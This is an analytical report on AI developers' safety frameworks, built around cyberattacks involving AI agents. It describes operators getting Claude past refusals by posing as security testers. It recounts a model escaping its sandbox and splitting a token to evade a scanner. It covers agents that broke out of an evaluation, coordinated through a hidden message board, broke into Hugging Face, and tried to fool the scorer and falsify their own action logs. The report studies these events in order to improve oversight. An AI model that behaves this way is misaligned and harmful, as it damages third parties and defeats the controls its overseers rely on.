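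Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in April 2026, would impose no requirements based on the model's hacking skill. Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview suggests it might restrict access anyway. If the model were among its most capable, Anthropic would also discuss the danger of autonomous sabotage in a Risk Report, where it could cite the stalling as evidence of safety.

Under Meta's 2025 framework, the model would probably count as High because it would give attackers enough help, even though it could not take over a well-protected corporate network alone. Meta could not release it without reducing the risk. If the model could also reliably find and exploit zero-day flaws faster than defenders could fix them, it might count as Critical, and Meta would have to stop development.

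None of the three companies would need proof of long-range autonomy before protecting the public from misuse of this model, and OpenAI did not wait for such proof with GPT-5.3-Codex. They differ more on how to handle the risk of a misaligned model inside the company. Google DeepMind has the clearest rule for that risk, which depends on stealth.

| Company and risk | What triggers action | Is autonomy required? | Which safeguards follow | Who decides |
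|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No | Misuse safeguards and a safety case before external release; stronger security for the weights | An internal "governance function" that version 3.1 does not name |
| Google DeepMind, misalignment | Enough stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out a loss of human control | Long-range autonomy is not required | Periodic risk assessments that include high-risk internal use; more monitoring if the risk is unacceptable | The same internal function |
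| Anthropic, cyber | No formal threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy as of April 2026; the company's own judgement | No fixed rule | For Mythos Preview, access for selected partners only | Anthropic's leadership |
| Anthropic, misalignment | A Risk Report on the company's most capable model | No, but it counts as evidence | Whatever the company concludes from the report | Anthropic's leadership, with outside review of some reports |
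| Meta, cyber (2025 version) | A model that enables a catastrophic scenario or gives significant help towards one | Automation is part of the main outcomes, but significant help is enough for High | No release at High; a halt to development at Critical | Company leaders, after internal review |

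## The GTG-1002 espionage campaign and attacks with a human in charge

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' computer systems. It labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Claude did most of the hacking, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The campaign is therefore a real-world test of whether attackers need a model that can work without direction.

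According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat reported four.

The group had written software that split each attack into small technical jobs, handed them to several copies of Claude and kept track of progress. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators pretended to be employees of security companies running defensive tests. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and Claude was not given the whole plan. The deception worked long enough for the group to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned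 the accounts it found and notified the affected organizations.

### Who did what

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at their peak often came several times a second. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic wrote that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign.

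| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organizations to attack |
| Getting in | Mapped the target's systems, found weaknesses, and wrote and tested attack code | Whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use them, especially on sensitive systems |
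| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Documented the attack so that another operator could take over | Nothing that Anthropic reported |

These decisions took little time. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In another, Claude worked on a stolen database for two to six hours before an operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Even with Claude's shortest time and the operator's longest, the operator accounted for only about 14% of the total in each example.

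Those figures leave out the work of building the attack software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The software also handled some tasks that might be credited to the model. It recorded the state of each attack and moved it from one phase to the next, which let campaigns resume after breaks over several days.

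Claude was also unreliable. Anthropic found that it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check all its claims, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### What the critics doubted

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because Anthropic had published few details they could check. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders look for the same attacker on their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. The Stack reported that an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote that the report "smells like bullshit" because it did not identify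 the tools or explain how a defender would recognize an AI agent.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but so did Meta, which released open models. Neither company's interest is evidence of how much of the hacking Claude did.

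Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she wrote that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the model's output was.

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately shared indicators of compromise with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He also conceded that the campaign, though the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, still needed a human operator, and said "that's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic".

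Private sharing addresses the complaint that Anthropic left defenders without help, but the public still can't check the 80–90% estimate. Anthropic's first announcement also greatly overstated the attack's speed by mistake. It said "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The estimate is best treated as an informed guess by the only party that could see the logs.

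Anthropic later published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which compares GTG-1002 with the other malicious users among 832 accounts the company had banned. GTG-1002 used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of hacking methods, while the median was 16. Dozens of actors rated medium-risk used about as many, and several low-risk ones used more. GTG-1002 stood out because it had Claude chain the techniques into a whole operation. Anthropic's next major threat report, in September 2026, did include indicators of compromise (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*), but these concerned later campaigns. The new material still doesn't show how often GTG-1002's operators had to correct Claude.

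### Why misuse does not need an autonomous model

Doubts about Claude's autonomy do not weaken the case for misuse safeguards. If people did much more of the work than Anthropic estimated, as critics argue, then a model with even less autonomy was useful to a state-backed espionage group. An operator can choose the target, notice false results and decide what to do next, while the model supplies speed and technical skill.

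An earlier case involved still more human direction. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organizations and extort them within a month. The model supplied the expertise the criminal lacked but relied heavily on people to direct it.

Monitoring exposed the GTG-1002 campaign, but a developer that used a conjunctive trigger for its misuse safeguards would have skipped monitoring along with the rest. The developer could point out that people had picked the campaign's targets, approved each escalation and weeded out invented results. It could then conclude that it had no duty to adopt safeguards, because nobody had demonstrated long-range autonomy.

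The campaign shows how such an attack can work, but it doesn't show that human-directed misuse has already caused severe harm as OpenAI defines it. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a think-tank memo, calls the campaign a notable development but says its impact is unknown. It is also unclear whether Claude would have met OpenAI's High threshold at the time. OpenAI did not treat any of its models as High in cybersecurity until five months later. A trigger based only on capability and set at that level might therefore have missed the campaign too.

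Autonomy still greatly affects the scale of misuse. If a model does 80% of the work, the same staff can run five times as many attacks. At 90% they can run ten times as many, which fits Klein's estimate that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. At 99% they could run a hundred times as many. This simple calculation assumes that skilled labour is the main limit and ignores the cost of building the software. It suggests that the last few human tasks are the most valuable to automate, which gives developers a reason to strengthen misuse safeguards as autonomy grows, but not to wait for full autonomy before applying any.

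OpenAI never proposed to wait for demonstrated long-range autonomy before adding safeguards against human attackers, and it did not wait with GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute is about safeguards against a misaligned model, which would have no criminal operator to help it. OpenAI's conjunctive trigger, which requires both cyber capability and long-range autonomy, applies only to those safeguards, so GTG-1002 does not show that it would let human-directed attackers through.

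### What a misaligned model would have to do without

GTG-1002's operators and their software helped Claude in several ways. Lacking some of this help would hinder a misaligned model inside an AI company more than lacking the rest.

Claude stopped before a break-in because the operators wanted to decide whether to proceed. A model acting against its developer would have no reason to ask for permission. It might not need the operators' software either, because companies build systems that keep notes, resume interrupted jobs and give models access to tools for ordinary engineering work. A misaligned model could use these systems for its own ends unless the company monitored or restricted them.

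The operators' checks on results would be harder to replace. A model that invented a password and tried it on an internal server would fail, and might raise an alarm. It could test its own claims, as Claude did when it tried stolen login details on different systems, but the operators still found false results afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists similar weaknesses in AI systems generally, which issued irrelevant commands, lost track of an operation's state and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. When the report came out in February 2026, nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real-world cyberattack from end to end.

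This supports part of OpenAI's case. An attack that succeeds because an operator catches the model's mistakes is poor evidence that the model could do the same damage alone, so GTG-1002 does not establish that models of that period needed misalignment safeguards. The safeguards may still have been needed, because the operators may have kept decisions for themselves that Claude could have made. A spy agency has good reasons to control which government it breaks into and what it steals, however capable its tools are.

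Some attackers have since given up more of that control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to criminals and lone individuals, who typically set the targets and review the stolen data. One financially motivated group, GTG-50020, sometimes had an operator define the scope for each target before AI agents started, and sometimes had agents look for and exploit weaknesses in live web applications without supervision. How much a person directs an attack can thus depend on how the attacker sets it up, as well as on what the model can do.

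### How many decisions count as direction

Autonomy comes in degrees, and GTG-1002 lies somewhere in the middle. The extortionist of early 2025 directed his model closely, while GTG-1002's operators intervened at four to six decision points per campaign. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyberdefence, contrasts this with the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out from start to finish. A safeguard threshold has to fall somewhere in this range, but OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, which rules out human direction, does not specify where.

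If every human decision counts as direction, Claude was not autonomous in this campaign, and neither was any model whose operator had to click "approve" once. Counting this way would make autonomy very easy to deny. But allowing a fixed number of decisions, such as five, would be arbitrary, because a campaign can last a day or a month and the decisions can be trivial or essential.

Counting the human decisions in an attack is not enough to show how close the model is to working alone. Suppose a hypothetical attack has five points at which a person reviews the model's work, and the attack fails if a serious error gets past any of them. A model that makes such an error 5% of the time at each point would succeed alone in about 77% of attempts (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With a 30% error rate, it would succeed alone in about 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). With a perfect reviewer, both models would succeed every time,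 and an outside observer would count five human decisions in each case, even though only the first model is close to autonomous.

A threshold for misalignment safeguards should count only human decisions that supply something the model lacks, such as a correction, a better plan or a restart after it stalls, and not decisions that merely give permission. The choice of target should count only if the model could not have chosen a workable one itself. A tester could apply this rule by replacing the operator with a script that approves everything and measuring how far the success rate falls.

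By this standard, parts of the GTG-1002 campaign look fairly autonomous. In the database example, Claude searched the data, created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed its work. Whether a whole intrusion would have succeeded without the operators depends on how often they caught an error that would have ruined it. Anthropic did not report that number, which is close to what Easterly asked for. OpenAI's experts faced the same problem when they judged that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy. Without a rule for which kinds of human help count, two experts could watch the same attack and reasonably disagree about whether the model carried it out alone.

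## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that works through a task with tools such as a command line. These agents ran on OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skill, in a sandbox that should have kept them off the internet. Unlike in the GTG-1002 campaign, no person chose the targets or approved the main steps. The case is much closer than GTG-1002 to the danger that OpenAI's disputed misalignment safeguards are meant to address, because the models acted against their developer's intentions from inside the company.

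### What OpenAI had published about autonomy

After GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI continued to treat its leading models as High in cybersecurity. In March 2026, it described GPT-5.4 Thinking as its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. Outside evidence on the model's autonomy was mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did clearly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking on CyScenarioBench, where GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing, but its performance declined in long scenarios that required sustained, coherent reasoning.

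In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI repeated its February position almost word for word, saying it had no evidence that the model had the misaligned tendencies or the long-range autonomy to steal its own weights or sabotage research. It again cited Terminal-Bench as a proxy, but added "observed limits in coherence and goal sustenance during internal usage", the kind of expert observation it had left out in February. It still didn't say how long the tasks were or how often the model lost track.

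GPT-5.6 Sol followed in the summer, and OpenAI treated it as High but not Critical in cybersecurity. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-5.6* that Sol scored 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, close to the ceiling of OpenAI's proxy for autonomy. He also noticed that the model overrode its users' restrictions too readily. METR (2026) could not robustly estimate how long a task Sol could complete, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat.

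### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

OpenAI had meanwhile built a much more persistent model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI limited access to it and monitored its use.

In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token. The model split the token into two pieces and wrote openly that it did this to evade the scanner. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers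 and returned to the user.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviewed everything the model had done in a session, rather than each action separately, and could pause the session. It restored limited access several weeks before it published the post.

OpenAI had evidence well before July that one of its models could work unsupervised for long periods and get past OpenAI's controls. It also added the kind of safeguard that critics had demanded in February. It did so because of what staff had seen and not, as far as the post shows, because the model had crossed a threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face attack do not link it to this model.

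### How the agents reached Hugging Face

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them spend six days at its offices and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI's technical report describes the research model as similar in scale to Sol and trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

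OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must retrieve hidden text, called a flag, by exploiting a particular flaw in a program. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible because the flaw didn't allow an attack.

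Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found that a server supplying software to the sandboxes also let them leave messages for one another. On 8 July, one agent started what became the main message board, where about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in that server that let them reach the internet.

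On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. The next day, agents broke in using those credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own software. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure. They ran code on 41 production machines and copied four private code repositories. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those already established on the message board when the attack began.

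### What the agents were after

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had the flags, because they had worked out how ExploitGym generated them. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they inferred that an automated scorer would reject any flag not obtained through the intended flaw. Much of their work went into trying to fool this scorer, including research into how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early accounts, such as the one in Fortune (2026), said they were looking for answers to the test.

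OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have the check. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents pursued a trivial goal with great persistence, but neither account suggests that they set out to harm Hugging Face or OpenAI. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to attack an outside company, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. A company that assesses a model's propensity to cause harm by looking only for hostile intentions could easily overlook this kind of behaviour.

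Other agents also provided much of the help that GTG-1002's human operators had given Claude. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. That second agent then assigned work to many others. Agents reproduced one another's discoveries before building on them. They sometimes interfered with each other's work, but the board preserved useful work when individual agents failed or ran out of budget. The invented model in the first section needed an accomplice to keep its notes and restart it, whereas in July other copies of the model did this.

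Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of it. They found that these agents made mistakes and tended to accept the attackers' point of view. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the account of motives, because the investigators could check the counts against the message board.

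### When people noticed

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team observed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software server and scanned the research network | Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not need to stop |
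| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the server and allowed cyber evaluations to resume |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to stop the test and then connect their agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings. The people leading the response on 5 July did not understand that agents had been communicating through the server, although another team had seen it happen in May. Rebuilding the server erased what the agents had written, but agents soon found a new way to post messages.

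The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

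An alert about an attack on OpenAI itself exposed them. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained control of the software server using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored passwords and keys, including some for the company's security monitoring tool. This closely resembles the loss of control described in the cyber row of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI found no effect on customer data.

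### Whether the attack met OpenAI's autonomy condition

Four days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project renewed his complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had argued in its defence in February that the model had not shown long-range autonomy. Johnston argued that this defence no longer held because the new models had operated independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Johnston asked where the safeguards were, now that a model had clearly shown this ability. Other experts in the article argued that the models had reached the Critical level.

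OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical level. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In that report, published on 26 August, OpenAI accepted much of the factual basis of Johnston's argument. It warned other organizations not to assume that sophisticated cyberattacks need continuous human direction, and wrote that the agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". But it did not say whether the models had long-range autonomy as its framework defines it, or whether misalignment safeguards had been required.

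Johnston's argument is convincing for the research model. Many of the agents ran for several days, and together they planned and carried out an intrusion into a real company's network without human direction. OpenAI itself uses a cyberattack as its example of what long-range autonomy makes possible.

No single agent did all of this, but OpenAI's definition excludes human direction, not help from other copies of the model, and a company that launches thousands of copies at once makes such help available. The damage was far below what OpenAI counts as severe harm, which leaves some doubt about whether the attack was "sufficient" to realize a High threat, as the definition requires. But the limited damage is weak evidence that the models could not have done more. The agents were looking for clues about a test and had no reason to cause as much damage as possible. Many of them, including all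 11 of the main coordinators, also stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

The case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents ran code on a Hugging Face machine and copied some private data, but they did so by reproducing an exploit or using credentials that other agents had found. Sol might have carried out a whole attack alone, but its small part in this one doesn't show that.

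Johnston's argument also leaves open what OpenAI should have concluded before the attack. If a conjunctive trigger requires demonstrated autonomy, and only a complete cyberattack counts as a demonstration, the safeguards come too late to prevent the first attack. A company could accept weaker evidence. By early July, OpenAI had seen its long-running model escape a sandbox, and agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, including some running on the research model, had taken over an internal server and kept control of it for days. After these incidents, OpenAI could no longer reasonably rule out long-range autonomy in models of this kind. A conjunctive trigger that used this standard for autonomy would have applied before the attack on Hugging Face.

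### Would a capability-only trigger have helped?

The attack may be a strong argument for requiring misalignment safeguards as soon as a model has high cyber capability, but whether that rule would have prevented it depends on which part of OpenAI's system failed. The failure could have been in the trigger (when safeguards are required), the scope (which activities they must cover), or the implementation (whether they work in practice).

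| Part of the system | What went wrong | Would a capability-only trigger have fixed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's reading required evidence of autonomy as well as High cyber capability | Yes for Sol; for the research model only if OpenAI had presumed it to be High |
| Scope | The framework covers "large-scale internal deployment", and key monitors did not run on the evaluations | Not by itself |
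| Implementation | The sandbox had unknown flaws, and staff did not stop the activity after earlier warnings | No, although an earlier safety review might have exposed some weaknesses |

#### Trigger

OpenAI already treated Sol as High, so a capability-only trigger would have required misalignment safeguards for any large-scale internal deployment of that model. The research model is a harder case, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym partly to find out how good the model was at hacking, and a trigger that depends on a test's results cannot protect the company during the test. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by presuming that the model was High, as it had done with GPT-5.3-Codex. It had good reason to, since the model was about the same size as Sol and its agents had taken part in the server takeover in June.

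#### Scope

Even with the right trigger, the evaluation might not have counted as "large-scale internal deployment". It was large, with tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, but few employees used the research model, and developers often test a model to help decide whether to deploy it. Because the phrase was undefined, OpenAI could have applied misalignment safeguards to its engineers' everyday use of models but not to ExploitGym.

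At the time of the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. These monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". If OpenAI had adopted the capability-only trigger in February and applied it only to ordinary internal use, it might have improved the monitors on its coding agents without noticing anything on ExploitGym. The company has since extended monitoring to training and evaluations in which its most capable models use tools.

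Better coverage would probably have helped. OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at detecting such behaviour. The safeguards on its commercial products also did well in later tests. In preliminary experiments, a system that reviews risky actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The instructions and software that customers' models normally run with made the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym.

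OpenAI therefore already had safeguards that could have helped, but had not applied them to the evaluation. It had a good reason to switch off the filters against hacking requests, which would have interfered with the test. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor can watch for an agent leaving its sandbox without stopping it from attempting the task.

#### Implementation

An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, responders knew that agents in an ExploitGym run were sending each other messages and using the software server to move through the network, and they still advised that the run could continue. If a monitor had alerted the same people on 10 July, under the same rules for stopping a test, they might have made the same decision. Neither a capability-only trigger nor a wider scope gives staff clear instructions about when to shut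 down an experiment.

The sandbox also shows that a safeguard is not enough on its own. OpenAI had restricted the agents' internet access and tested the sandbox, but the sandbox relied on a shared server that the agents could attack. OpenAI now says it needs several independent barriers, so that a flaw in one does not let agents out.

A capability-only trigger could still have helped indirectly. If OpenAI had adopted it in February, it would have needed a misalignment Safeguards Report for large-scale internal use of each model with High cyber capability. To write one properly, OpenAI would have had to list the plausible ways a model could escape its controls, and its Safety Advisory Group would have reviewed them. Somebody might have asked about test environments, shared servers, and what responders should do when an agent breaks a rule. Five months would have been enough to fix at least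 some of these problems.

But a report could also have covered only ordinary internal use, or stated that the model lacked autonomy and needed no new protections. The attack is therefore clearer evidence for covering evaluations and training than for choosing one trigger over the other. Under either trigger, OpenAI could have prevented the breach by monitoring every run in which a capable model used tools and stopping runs after serious violations.

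### Why this does not settle the case of GPT-5.3-Codex

The attack cannot show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. The agents ran on later models. One of these models did most of the work, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing power than customers can use, and those agents were more likely to join the message board.

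OpenAI's later observations modestly support its judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex. Its staff saw GPT-5.5 lose coherence and drift from its goals, and OpenAI reports that models before its long-running one tended to give up when they met a barrier. If those later and generally stronger models had trouble sustaining a task, GPT-5.3-Codex probably did too. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which has not published the underlying observations.

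A judgement that there is no evidence of long-range autonomy can quickly become outdated. OpenAI made that judgement about GPT-5.5 less than three months before the attack on Hugging Face. It covered only GPT-5.5, while OpenAI's researchers were already training models that could work longer and were harder to stop. A company that checks for autonomy only when it prepares a public release can miss it in the models its staff are testing.

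## GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's rules since August 2026

On 7 August 2026, less than three weeks after learning that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. By December it had introduced several new safeguards against misaligned models, none of which depends on demonstrated long-range autonomy.

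### How much autonomy the Critical threshold includes

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to count as Critical:

- **Exploits:** the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and turn them into working exploits "without human intervention".
- **Attacks:** the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal".

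OpenAI uses nearly the same wording for the highest cyber tier in the framework it wrote for regulators. Its examples include "self-directed campaign orchestration" and sustained operations without human intervention.

A model that qualifies through attacks almost certainly has long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, so also requiring that autonomy would exclude hardly any of these models.

Such a condition could still exclude some models that qualify through exploits, such as one that can break into a browser unaided but can't find its way through a company's network. Exempting that model from misalignment safeguards would be odd, because it could find flaws in its own sandbox. The choice between a trigger based on capability alone and one that also requires autonomy therefore matters much more at the High level, where OpenAI no longer requires a model to work without human intervention.

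### Were the July models already Critical?

Some of the experts Nolan quoted in July thought the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached Critical. OpenAI disagreed at least about GPT-5.6 Sol, writing on 7 August that it had assessed "previous models", including Sol, as High. It is unclear whether "previous models" included the research model that ran most of the agents, which OpenAI had described in July as even more capable than Sol. When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, it called Astra the first model at that level, so it had not designated the research model as Critical.

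The best argument that the research model was Critical is that its agents chose the target and method of attack themselves, and OpenAI later accepted that the target was hardened. It is less clear that their strategy was novel. Exposed credentials are a common way into a network, but the agents also exploited unknown flaws. The argument based on exploits is weaker, because the flaws were in a handful of products rather than "many" critical systems. Hundreds of agents worked together, some with unusually large computing budgets, so it is hard to say what the model could do in a more ordinary setting.

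This evidence falls short of proof, but OpenAI wrote in May that it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. After the attack, OpenAI would have found it difficult to rule out Critical for the research model. A Critical rating would also have avoided the argument over whether a test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical models throughout development.

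OpenAI promised in July to take its review of the incident to its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, called the incident the biggest test yet of OpenAI's governance, which is supposed to let the committee halt a release.

### How Astra came to be rated Critical

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI announced or did |
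|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, paused work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent |
| 18 August | Announced wider monitoring rules and a two-week pause in some training, and promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical |

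The paused training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause applied to OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold longer.

OpenAI applied the first safeguards more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical. In February, when it presumed that GPT-5.3-Codex was High, it had used the same standard for hacking but not for long-range autonomy.

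On 1 September, OpenAI published some of its evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than Sol on this test with far fewer tokens, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

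These results are impressive, but most concern finding and exploiting flaws. They do not show that Astra could run a long campaign inside a defended network. The term "expert-led" also does not specify how much the experts helped. OpenAI explained the threshold to readers as the ability to do this work "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than "without human intervention". GTG-1002's operators, for example, did not guide each step, but they intervened at every important stage.

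OpenAI nevertheless required safeguards against misalignment as well as misuse. It argued that a model with advanced hacking skills "could itself cause cyber harm if misaligned", and applied this reasoning to internal development and external deployment. It did not mention the autonomy condition it had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, perhaps because it thought the Critical threshold already covered autonomy. But most of the evidence it published on 1 September did not come from tests of autonomy.

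### The new monitoring rule

In its post of 18 August, OpenAI required monitoring of models "of Sol capability or higher" during all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, including for ordinary work.

| Rule | Models covered | Activities covered | Must someone show autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment safeguards in the 2025 framework, as OpenAI interprets them | High cyber capability and long-range autonomy | Large-scale internal deployment | Yes |
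| General monitoring rule, August 2026 | At least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools | No |
| Additional monitoring for Astra, August 2026 | Astra | All use with tools | No |
| Strictest security for research computing, August 2026 | Astra and models built for cyber work | Their workloads, plus all other cyber-related work | No |

The general rule depends on how capable a model is and whether it has tools, so a team training a new model as capable as Sol cannot avoid monitoring by showing that the model stalls after an hour. Access to tools is a sensible condition because a model cannot attack other systems without some way to act on them, and a company can check that access far more easily than it can measure autonomy.

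A defender of the conjunctive trigger could object that OpenAI chose Sol as the cutoff because agents running on Sol had taken part in a real attack, so OpenAI still waited for autonomy to be demonstrated, but by a class of models rather than by each model. That may well explain the choice. But a rule that requires a demonstration first offers no protection against the first model to show a dangerous ability. The August rule at least covers every later model of similar capability from the start of its training with tools.

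The rule also differs from the capability-only trigger that OpenAI's critics wanted in February. OpenAI set the cutoff at Sol, a later model, rather than at High cyber capability. GPT-5.3-Codex, which was probably less capable than Sol, would not have qualified. OpenAI did not explain how it measures "Sol capability". A small model trained mainly for hacking could be better than Sol at breaking into computers and worse at everything else. The strict security rules would cover such a model, but the monitoring rule might not.

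### How the monitors work and what they cost

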